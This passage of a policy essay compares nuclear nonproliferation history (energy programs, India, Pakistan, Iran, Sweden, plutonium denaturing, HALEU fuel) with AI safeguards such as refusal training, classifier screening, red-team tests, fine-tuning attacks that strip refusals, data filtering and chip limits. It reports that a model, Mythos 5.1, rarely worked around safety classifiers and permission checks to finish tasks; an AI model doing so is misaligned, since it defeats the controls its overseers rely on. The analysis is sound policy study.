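In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller looked only at the effect of energy programs, which he defined as having a power reactor running or under construction. He left out research reactors. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had an energy program and never took major steps toward a bomb. Another 17 countries sought a bomb at some time from 1954 on. Ten of the 17 had an energy program while they were seeking a bomb, but only five had one before they started: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of those five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

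Miller also calculated how often countries started weapons programs between 1954 and 2000. The last column of the table shows his rates multiplied by the number of years he observed.

| What counts as an energy program | Yearly rate with one | Yearly rate without one | Weapons programs started, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% | 1 and 14 |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% | 4 and 11 |

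If only running reactors count, countries with nuclear power started weapons programs slightly less often than others. If reactors under construction count too, they started them about two and a half times as often as others. That higher rate is based on four weapons programs. Miller lists five countries whose energy program came before their weapons program, but the rates probably leave out one of them because they depend on whether a reactor existed the year before.

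Miller thinks the raw rates are weak evidence, because countries with power reactors differ from others in ways that also affect their ability and desire to build a bomb. They tend to be richer and more industrialized, so they could build one more easily with or without reactors. They may also be in safer regions or have nuclear-armed allies, and so have less reason to want one. He therefore ran nine regressions, using three measures of an energy program and different sets of controls. None showed a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level, and in seven the estimated effect was negative. With the broadest measure and controls for wealth and industry, countries with energy programs still had an estimated 40% higher odds of starting a weapons program in a given year. In the same model, industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold.

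Miller acknowledges that a real effect could easily go undetected because weapons programs are so rare. The results can also depend on a single country. Without controls for wealth or industry, his broadest measure came close to showing a significant effect, but it no longer did once he dropped Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began.

The figures for acquiring the bomb are just as fragile. Four of the nine countries that had a nuclear energy program while seeking the bomb acquired it (44%), as did three of the eight that had no program (37.5%). North Korea is counted among the eight, though it briefly had power reactors under construction. Counting it in the first group instead would change the rates to 50% and about 29%.

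Miller explains the missing effect by arguing that an energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Such a program buys from foreign companies, occupies large and visible sites, and usually comes with inspectors. He looked at 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb. Analysts underestimated the weapons effort in 15% of the assessments of countries with an energy program and in 52% of the others. But they overestimated it in 48% of the first group and 15% of the second, so they were hardly more accurate overall about countries with energy programs. The sample may be skewed because the government chose which assessments to release.

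Countries seeking the bomb were also more likely to face American sanctions if they had a nuclear energy program. Those with a program were under sanctions in 29% of the years Miller studied, compared with 9% for those without one. Sanctions could also hurt them more, because most power reactors need enriched fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that built its own enrichment plant to avoid relying on foreign fuel would attract suspicion.

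### Help without dependence

A country that sends students to Argonne and buys a small research reactor gains expertise but hardly depends on its supplier. If the supplier cuts it off, its scientists keep their training and it loses no electricity. Fuhrmann's data include many such countries, more than 20 of which signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller singles out the countries with the most to lose from a cutoff, and he suggests that this difference could explain why cooperation agreements raise the risk of proliferation while energy programs do not. On this reading, Atoms for Peace was most dangerous in its early years, when it supplied knowledge and research reactors but few countries relied on it for electricity.

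A country can come close to a bomb without appearing in the data as seeking one, so Miller's finding doesn't answer Wohlstetter's argument. Miller cites a count of 21 countries, 15 of them with nuclear energy programs, that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. Miller replies that a country without a bomb can't start a nuclear war, and that intelligence and the threat of sanctions are a large part of why many of these countries went no further.

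Both studies also have a problem that more data would not solve, because countries choose whether to accept nuclear help and suppliers choose whom to help. Suppliers may have kept power reactors away from the most dangerous governments. Miller found two cases in which they tried, Libya and Iran, and they succeeded only in Libya. The countries that chose nuclear power may also have cared less about weapons to begin with. Miller controlled for the most obvious differences but could not rule this out.

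The same difficulty affects research on the other half of the bargain, the promise not to build weapons. In a 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the NPT with similar non-members and estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far. But a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so researchers can't be sure the countries they matched were really alike. If the estimate is roughly right, the treaty may have offset some of the risk that the aid created.

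Some experts use an argument like Miller's to support new exports. In a letter that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance publicized, nonproliferation specialists argued that a cooperation agreement would subject Saudi Arabia's program to American conditions and make a Saudi bomb less likely. The argument is more convincing for reactors that run on imported fuel than for an enrichment plant, which would make Saudi Arabia less dependent on foreign suppliers.

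### India: a research reactor and a promise

India's program is the clearest case of civilian aid helping a country build a bomb. Canada provided the CIRUS research reactor at Trombay, near Mumbai, in 1956, according to the Simons Centre for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Research's *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2016). The United States supplied heavy water for it. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. That meant no foreign supplier could stop the reactor by withholding enriched fuel. The device India exploded in 1974 used plutonium separated from the reactor's spent fuel.

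The two countries also trained Indian scientists and helped pay for the program. Fuhrmann cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, Albert's wife, who pointed out that this help came before India showed a strong interest in nuclear explosives. Both of Fuhrmann's lists date India's weapons program to 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test and two years after China defeated India in a border war. This fits his finding that aid is most dangerous in countries under threat. The donors could not have foreseen China's test when they gave the help, and by 1964 they could not take back what India had learned.

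CIRUS produced no electricity, so it falls outside Miller's definition of an energy program. India also built power reactors, and according to Miller it used them to justify other plants that helped it produce material for weapons. American analysts generally judged India's progress correctly or overestimated it. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s but then waived them because it had other priorities in the region. India's test did lead exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

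### Pakistan: a stolen design

Pakistan started its weapons program in January 1972, after losing a war with India. Its first power reactor began operating eleven months later. Like India, it used nuclear power to justify facilities that later helped it make weapons material. Its plans to import a reprocessing plant were visible, so American pressure could interfere with them in the 1970s, which made that route to the bomb harder.

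Pakistan's main route to the bomb was uranium enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium for power reactors. In 1975 he took centrifuge designs and details of suppliers home. In the early 1980s, China also gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs.

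Neither study measures the most important civilian contribution to Pakistan's bomb, the designs Khan took from the nuclear power industry. No government had agreed to share them, and he did not need a reactor in Pakistan to use them. A supplier could have refused Pakistan all assistance and still lost the technology through an employee. Khan's network later passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s, as it did on India, but waived them when it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

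### Iran: a reason to enrich

American nuclear cooperation with Iran began in 1957. In the 1960s the United States gave Iran a research reactor in Tehran and weapons-grade uranium to fuel it. Work on a power reactor at Bushehr started in 1975 but stopped around the time of the 1979 revolution. Iran began a weapons program during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. One of Fuhrmann's lists includes an earlier weapons program, under the shah from 1974 to 1978.

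Iran began to pursue uranium enrichment in the late 1980s, and Khan's network supplied much of the centrifuge technology. The early American aid had given Iran a reactor and trained people. The Bushehr project gave it a civilian reason to enrich, and Article IV of the NPT gave it a legal argument for doing so. For decades, it was unclear whether the program's purpose was civilian or military. In 2007, American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003, but they noted that its civilian enrichment was continuing.

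Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, after years of sanctions. Miller attributes the sanctions partly to American pressure on other countries and notes that they went far beyond nuclear trade. Cutting off reactor supplies alone would have put little pressure on a country with one power reactor and plenty of oil and gas. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%.

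Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and a new war began on February 28, 2026. Reports differ on whether nuclear sites were hit again. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* reports no major strikes on them since June 2025, while the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that American and Israeli attacks hit the sites again in 2026. In mid-November Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and its terms were met.

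The IAEA could not say where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* found no verified evidence that it had. The article also reported that Mohammad Javad Larijani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, had said Iran might enrich uranium to 90%, which is weapons-grade, for nuclear propulsion. That would give Iran a civilian reason to make such uranium, but his remark was not an official decision. Some Iranians were calling for the country to leave the NPT. Inspectors were still visiting only the power reactor at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel.

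### Sweden: a plan that suppliers could stop

Sweden created its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly as a foundation for nuclear weapons, which is what critics of nuclear power feared countries would do. The reactors were meant to produce electricity, with plutonium as a by-product.

By the early 1960s the plan had run into trouble with suppliers. Miller explains that the heavy water in Sweden's power reactors came from the United States, and that using those reactors for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. Sweden also needed a reprocessing plant, but its civilian program would be too small to justify one economically until 1975. In 1963 Swedish officials concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium made more financial sense. These would produce plutonium less suited to weapons and need American fuel, which came with American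 inspections. The United States had kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose such reactors.

The civilian program had given Sweden the reactors and trained people it would need for a bomb, while making it dependent on a country that didn't want it to have one. Miller does not claim that this dependence was the only reason Sweden gave up the idea. Researchers also disagree about how far Sweden went. One of the lists Fuhrmann used gives it a weapons program from 1946 to 1969, while Miller's source lists it as only exploring the option. Sweden therefore counts as seeking the bomb in one dataset but not in the other.

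Taiwan offers more direct evidence that dependence on American fuel gave the United States leverage. It started a weapons program and then began building power reactors. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said that Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons program in the late 1970s, as did South Korea, which faced similar American threats. But both also relied on the United States for military protection, and Miller grants that friendly countries are easy cases for his argument.

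### Dependence on foreign AI

A country that obtains foreign chips and models becomes more capable immediately. It may also become easier to restrain, depending on what it gets and how much losing further supplies would hurt it.

Hosted access to AI models most closely resembles reactor fuel, because the customer needs it continuously. It also lets the developer see the customer's requests, much as foreign companies and inspectors could observe a nuclear power program. Chips create a weaker dependence. Open-weight models create none, and neither did the reactor information released at Geneva in 1955.

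Timing is a more serious difference. Sweden would have needed years of further work, including building a reprocessing plant, to turn its reactors into a source of bombs, which gave the United States time to notice and apply pressure. Someone who uses a hosted model for a cyberattack may need only hours, and can do the damage before the developer closes the account. The threat of a cutoff could still deter a government whose companies and hospitals rely on the model every day, but only if that government believed the supplier could trace the attack back to it.

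Dependence on a supplier should work better against a slower project, such as an attempt to train a rival frontier model. That takes large, visible data centers and many advanced chips, so the supplier has a better chance of finding out in time and has something valuable to withhold. The supplier must also be willing to act, which the United States often was not with India and Pakistan, and must remain hard to replace. Miller (2017) warns in the policy brief *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the United States loses leverage as its share of the reactor market shrinks. The same would apply to American chips if China could offer good substitutes.

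The contrast between Fuhrmann's results and Miller's also matters for plans to share AI with poorer countries. Training for local experts and a modest supply of computing power, two of the benefits on O'Keefe's list, resemble what Atoms for Peace offered in the 1950s. If the program ended, the recipient would keep the skills and lose little. A country that ran much of its economy on a foreign AI model would be easier to restrain, but its government would have good reason to avoid that dependence.

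## Can the dangerous use be engineered out?

A supplier's threat to cut a country off works only if the supplier is willing to carry it out. Since 1946 engineers have looked for a more dependable safeguard, a form of nuclear technology that can make power but not a bomb, whoever owns it. They largely succeeded with uranium by keeping enrichment low. They failed with plutonium, though parts of the nuclear industry kept claiming success with it long after weapon designers had shown otherwise. AI developers are now trying to separate useful skills from dangerous ones, also with uneven results.

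### Denatured plutonium

Lilienthal's consultants relied on denaturing reactor fuel, or mixing in other isotopes, so that nations could safely hold it. Isotopes of an element behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, denatured uranium-235 and plutonium would be unusable in a bomb by any method then known but would work just as well in a reactor. A country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. The consultants expected reactors using denatured fuel to supply about half the power in any large nuclear industry, and the Authority's own plants, which would make the fuel, to supply the rest.

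The consultants could not publish the technical details, and the public overestimated what denaturing could do. Time called it the "heart & soul" of the plan. Within two weeks General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered a group of its scientists to clarify the matter. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, signed a statement denying that denaturing alone could make a control system safe, which the State Department (1946) released in April. In the full text, reproduced with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the group estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. They warned that other governments should not count on even one year unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

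The reasoning was sound for uranium, which a supplier can dilute with uranium-238 and which only an enrichment plant can concentrate again, but it was wrong for plutonium. *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) traces the mistake to plutonium-240, an isotope that forms alongside plutonium-239 in any reactor and gives off stray neutrons that can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. The consultants had assumed that overcoming such a problem would take a major scientific effort. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, and kept the test secret. In 1970 J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned in public that people had "dangerously exaggerated" the old notion, but he gave no details.

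The secrecy mattered because reprocessing plants were then for sale. France sold one to Japan in 1971 and agreed to sell another to Pakistan in 1974. West Germany included one in a 1975 nuclear deal with Brazil, and defended the deal partly by claiming that plutonium from power reactors would not make effective weapons. In September 1976 a team under Albert Wohlstetter, which included Jones, found two declassified memos from 1945 that undermined the claim. The US energy research agency tried to reclassify the information. When that failed, Mark gave a series of briefings in November 1976 with Robert Selden of the Livermore weapons laboratory. On his last slide, Selden called the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious". The government disclosed the 1962 test in July 1977. Jones believes the disclosures added to the pressure on France and West Germany, which never completed the sales to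 Pakistan and Brazil.

People still made the claim. In 1993 a director of Tokyo Electric Power compared making a bomb from civilian plutonium to building a plane with iron. In 2002 Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, wanted looser safeguards on plutonium with a high share of plutonium-240, but the agency did not adopt them. Other engineers proposed adding plutonium-238, whose heat would hinder a bomb-maker, but nobody has done this. Jones thinks the industry plays down the danger because it fears restrictions on plutonium fuel. He has argued one side of this dispute for forty years, but the US government agrees with him on the main point, that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons. Pellaud and others argue instead that no country would choose such awkward material. Jones answers that a country might well choose it if it already had a stock and would need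 much time and money to make anything better.

### Lower enrichment

Ordinary power-reactor fuel has a much stronger barrier to weapons use. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Science* that uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% can't sustain an explosive chain reaction in any quantity. Such fuel gives the few countries with enrichment plants a head start toward bomb material, but for everyone else the barrier doesn't depend on inspectors or promises.

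Many research reactors ran on weapons-grade uranium because the United States had stopped keeping to its own 20% ceiling on exports. In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a separate program at Argonne National Laboratory to convert them to fuel with just under 20% uranium-235. A research reactor needs a certain amount of uranium-235 in a small core, so a reactor switching from 90% fuel has to fit more than four times as much uranium into the same space. Argonne and its partners therefore developed denser fuels, which let many reactors switch without losing much performance.

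By the early 2020s, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for weapons and nonproliferation, counted more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants that had converted or shut down. This figure somewhat overstates the engineering success, because it includes reactors that closed without switching to new fuel. In 2016 the US National Academies counted 74 civilian research reactors that still used highly enriched uranium or planned to, eight of them in the United States. Some were high-performance reactors that couldn't convert without a denser fuel than any yet approved.

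Governments looked for a similar technical fix for plutonium in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. President Jimmy Carter, who opposed commercial reprocessing, launched the study in October 1977, and experts from more than 40 countries worked on it until February 1980. They endorsed converting research reactors to uranium enriched to 20% or less, but found no technical solution for plutonium. Engineering could make it considerably harder for terrorists to steal the material, but it could do little to stop a government that owned the plant from diverting it. France, Japan and others continued reprocessing.

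Reprocessing engineers tried again in the 2000s, when President George W. Bush's administration promoted methods that leave plutonium mixed with uranium or with other elements from the spent fuel, some of them highly radioactive, instead of producing it in pure form. In *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (2009), Robert Bari of Brookhaven National Laboratory and colleagues from other US laboratories compared three families of these methods with the standard process. They found only a modest improvement, mostly against terrorists and other non-state groups, because a government with a reprocessing plant already employs chemists who could finish the separation. The 1980 evaluation had reached much the same conclusion.

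### Reactor fuel at nearly 20%

The dispute has since moved to uranium. Many companies now want to build small or unconventional reactors that need high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which contains 10% to 20% uranium-235. Very small reactors lose so many neutrons that some could not start up on ordinary fuel. Most designers prefer 19.75%, just under the legal limit. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, estimates that these projects require from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of HALEU.

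Kemp and his four co-authors, including the weapon designer Richard Garwin, estimate that uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon. By that estimate, a single new reactor might contain enough for a bomb, and a country with such a reactor might be only days away from a weapon. They want the government to cap the enrichment of power-reactor fuel at between 10% and 12%, or to guard larger amounts of HALEU as strictly as weapons material. Current US and international standards call for detecting a theft of HALEU early, while the stricter standard for weapons material calls for preventing the theft.

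Kemp and colleagues also trace the history of the 20% line. In 1954 Los Alamos studied which uranium the United States could safely export with research reactors under Atoms for Peace. The Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% was useless for weapons in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% had "weapon significance" if a country had enough of it. It allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more, and it kept the quantities small. After a further study in the mid-1960s, the Commission wrote domestic security rules that exempted any quantity below 20%, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the same line in 1979. These later rules dropped the original limit on quantity. Kemp and colleagues can't say why, because the details are still secret. They suggest that regulators saw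 little risk in the small amounts that research reactors used, and that an industry panel expected plutonium to become the standard fuel anyway.

Critics of the article by Kemp and colleagues dispute both its physics and its estimate of the cost. *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Cosgrove and Read, 2024) finds the case for a practical weapon unconvincing. It also describes the effect of a lower enrichment limit on nuclear technology as "real and meaningful", whereas Kemp and colleagues had expected only modest economic consequences for many designs. The American Nuclear Society (2024), which has more than 10,000 members, raised concerns in an open letter to the editor of *Science*. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, responded for the government in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*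 (2025). She was finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report on the fuel's proliferation risks, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). She listed the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel as important factors alongside enrichment.

Outsiders can't settle the technical question, since the best calculations are classified. In 2018 the US industry's lobbying organization asked the government to make more than 100 tons of HALEU available each year. Congress and the Energy Department then committed billions of dollars to the reactors and their fuel before the NNSA planned a fresh study of the risk. That order is discouraging, because a lower enrichment limit would now cost much more to impose than it would have in 2018.

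### Training a model to refuse

AI developers usually start with post-training, in which they give a model dangerous requests and adjust its weights to make refusals more likely. This changes how the model responds but does not remove the underlying knowledge. Developers can also keep a version without this training. Anthropic uses one, which it calls "helpful-only", to find out what a model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

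Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports how well refusal works. The company sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time from its training alone, and 99.53% of the time in Anthropic's own chat product, where standing instructions remind it about safety. It almost never refused the harmless requests sent for comparison. Graders were strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Still, four recent Claude models did better on the same test without the instructions, so more capable models don't automatically refuse more reliably. Reviewers also found that in long conversations Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

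Refusals offer almost no protection against someone who can retrain the model. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) undid a commercial model's refusals with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards. The scientists of 1946 had expected undoing denaturing to take at least a year only if a country still had to build a separation plant.

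### One model with two levels of safeguards

Developers can also put a separate system between the user and the model. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations only. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxes for users of Mythos 5.1.

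Cybersecurity screening has two stages. A small program called a probe monitors the activity inside the model and flags any traffic that seems to concern hacking or computer security. A second AI model, trained on examples of forbidden exchanges and simulated attacks, then checks that traffic. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's services, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the time that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

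Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its cyber protections off to measure what the safeguards block. In one test, the model had to turn crashes that an earlier model had found in a since-patched version of Firefox into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5, another recent model. The test left out some of the browser's other defenses, so it overstates how easily the model could attack a real user. Because the screening caught every kind of cyber test that Anthropic tried, the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

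Outside testers mostly confirmed that the screening is hard to get around. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests and found no general way past it. Its testers produced a working attack in four sessions, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs, also hired by Anthropic, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could use as a weapon. Gray Swan built an automated attacker, tried it on 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and got useful information on two. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could spend far longer than 74 hours. Anthropic itself says defeating the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

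The screening also obstructs legitimate work. For the first pair, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions and that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that programmers can now expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change rather than better screening, since the company now lets everyone use the model to find flaws in source code. The biology safeguards fire 85% less often on elementary biology and medical questions than they did at first, but research questions in the life sciences still go to the Opus models.

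For the public, the arrangement is a little like lowering enrichment. Ordinary customers still get some of the sensitive skill, but no more than an older model has. That limit also moves. In June, Fable 5 passed biology requests to Opus 4.8, and by September they were going to the more capable Opus 5. Lilienthal's consultants similarly warned that the line between safe and dangerous nuclear activities "will not stay fixed".

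Reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% stays unfit for a bomb whoever owns it, so the supplier doesn't need to stay involved after shipping it. Fable 5.1's extra safeguards, by contrast, work only while Anthropic keeps running them and keeps the weights to itself. Anyone who stole the weights would have the full model without any screening, and could soon train away its refusals. Anthropic therefore counts security against theft of the weights among its protections against biological and chemical weapons. It also worries about distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model that lacks the safeguards.

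Software has one advantage over uranium because the company can correct it at any time. After Los Alamos designers learned that plutonium-240 offered little protection, nobody could improve the plutonium already in foreign hands, whereas Anthropic can retrain its screening the day after someone defeats it. But an AI model, unlike a fuel pellet, can interfere with its own safeguards. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related problems made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

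### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer that publishes its weights can't screen anyone's requests, so any protection has to be in the weights. Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive retraining. During the model's own training, they repeatedly simulate an attacker's retraining and adjust the weights so the simulated attack fails. Tamirisa and colleagues reported promising results with this method in 2024, but Qi and colleagues soon found that small changes to the attack could defeat it. As of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute still judged such techniques inadequate.

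Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text that might help someone make a biological weapon. To filter the data, they searched each document for suspicious terms, then used a small AI model to select which flagged documents to remove. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

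The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. To undo filtering, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, whereas removing a refusal only exposes what the model already knows. This makes filtering the closest thing AI has to low-enriched fuel, because the protection comes from what the model or fuel lacks and remains in place wherever it is taken.

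The comparison has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, so a model that can search the web or read a user's documents can find some of what was filtered out of its training data. The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the experiment can't rule out that a much larger model could work out missing facts from the rest of biology. An enrichment plant is also far harder to obtain than a collection of scientific papers.

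### Limits built into chips

A limit built into the chip would apply to anyone who needed that chip, including someone with stolen or freely published weights. Gomes favors this approach. One proposal, FlexHEG (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would add a secure component to AI chips to check that each job followed agreed rules. In a related technique called attestation, the chip signs a record of what it is running, which a regulator could verify. Chips might, for instance, log every training run and limit the computing power available to jobs without a valid record. Simpler versions would only check where a chip is.

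These are still mostly proposals. Gomes notes that chips already in use lack any such component, that records would be hard to check on a huge scale, and that civil liberties could be endangered. He only partly resolves another problem, which is that chip limits are much better suited to controlling the making of new models than the misuse of existing ones. A cap on computing could stop a secret attempt to train a frontier model, which needs many thousands of chips for months. It would hardly affect someone who wanted to remove the refusals from an open-weight model, since that takes minutes, and smaller models now run on consumer hardware.

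### Are the product and the danger one artifact?

An AI model has many skills, and the useful and dangerous ones overlap more in some fields than in others. This complicates an argument often made by people who doubt that a nuclear-style bargain could work for AI, which is that the product and the danger are the same thing. Fable and Mythos seem to support that argument because they are the same file, but that one file contains skills that overlap to different degrees.

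In programming, harmless and dangerous uses overlap heavily. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards against hacking on, scored 55.8%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score. The gap understates how many tasks they affected, because Opus 4.8 took over the blocked cybersecurity tasks and presumably solved some of them.

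Some evidence suggests that a model can be excellent at finding software flaws, which is the skill defenders need most, and much weaker at exploiting them, which is the skill attackers need. In a test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had similar success rates at finding flaws (78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4%), but they turned a flaw into full control of a program 17, 13 and 4 times. However, nobody deliberately trained Opus 5 to have that gap, and newer models have been closing it. Defenders also write attacks, to prove that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair.

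Anthropic draws its line partly by the form of the software a user has. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the form programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form customers receive. A program's owner usually has the source code and an intruder often doesn't, so this is a sensible way to guess which one the user is. The guess can be wrong, because much important software is open source and attackers can read it too. The Trajectory Labs sessions show how hard it is to separate harmful uses of the skill from legitimate ones, because what Fable 5.1 contributed to the successful attacks was material its policy allows, such as explanations and small general-purpose tools. For cyber attacks, then, the claim that the product and the danger are one artifact mostly holds.

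Dangerous uses are easier to engineer out in biology, because few customers need detailed knowledge of how to obtain or enhance a dangerous virus. *Deep Ignorance* found that a small model could do without this knowledge and lose little else. Mythos 5.1, by comparison, has extensive knowledge of virology, and scored 0.58 on a practical test where human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic treats it as able to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon. Anthropic does not think the model can replace the rare specialists needed to make a new one, because the model produces few original ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would notice.

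But removing facts about viruses would not remove a general ability to plan research. In another of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. An ability that lets a scientist work well outside her own field would be valuable in almost any laboratory and would also help somebody designing a weapon.

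Medical research is also close to the dangerous knowledge. Mythos 5.1 can design proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. In laboratory tests across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Scientists outside the vetted program can't use it for this work, because Fable 5.1 routes their questions to the Opus models. With screening, Anthropic can at least open the same model to a vetted laboratory. A developer that had filtered the knowledge out would have to train it back in for the virologists who need it, and then guard a second, more dangerous model.

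## Can supplying a service replace owning the technology?

A country can generate nuclear electricity with imported fuel, without an enrichment plant of its own. Since the 1970s governments have tried several times to make foreign fuel so dependable that few countries would bother to enrich uranium themselves. AI developers do something similar when they sell hosted access to a model and keep its weights. Both arrangements require the customer to trust that the supply will continue and the supplier to trust that the customer can't use what it buys to become a producer.

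Enrichment is cheapest in large plants, so a country with one or two reactors would usually pay more to enrich its own uranium than to buy it enriched from a foreign company. The main civilian reason to enrich anyway is fear that a supplier will stop deliveries in a political quarrel. If other governments could remove that fear, a country that still built a plant would attract suspicion. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that only multinational facilities should enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. President George W. Bush took a harder line in February 2004, calling on suppliers to guarantee fuel to countries that renounced both activities, and to refuse to sell either kind of plant to any country that didn't already have a working one.

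### A share in someone else's plant

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and founded Urenco to do it. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company today, and two German utilities own the rest. A committee of the three governments has to agree before Urenco shares its technology with anyone else. All three countries have the technology and a plant. At Urenco's later plant in New Mexico, by contrast, the centrifuges are "black boxes", which the American operators run without learning how to make them. This is a sensible precaution, because Khan had taken Urenco's designs to Pakistan.

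France designed Eurodif so that its partners would never learn the technology. It formed the company in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to build a plant at Tricastin, in southern France. The plant pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, an older method than the centrifuge, and only France knew how to make the barriers. The partners helped pay for the plant and received enriched uranium in proportion to what they paid. Russia set up a similar company with Kazakhstan in 2007 at Angarsk, in Siberia, and Armenia and Ukraine later bought shares. Russia's partners are also entitled to enriched uranium but not to the technology.

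Eurodif's arrangement is the better one for preventing proliferation, because a shareholder that leaves takes no know-how with it. But it gives the shareholder little security of supply, because the plant is in another country, which can refuse to export the uranium.

### Three reserves of fuel

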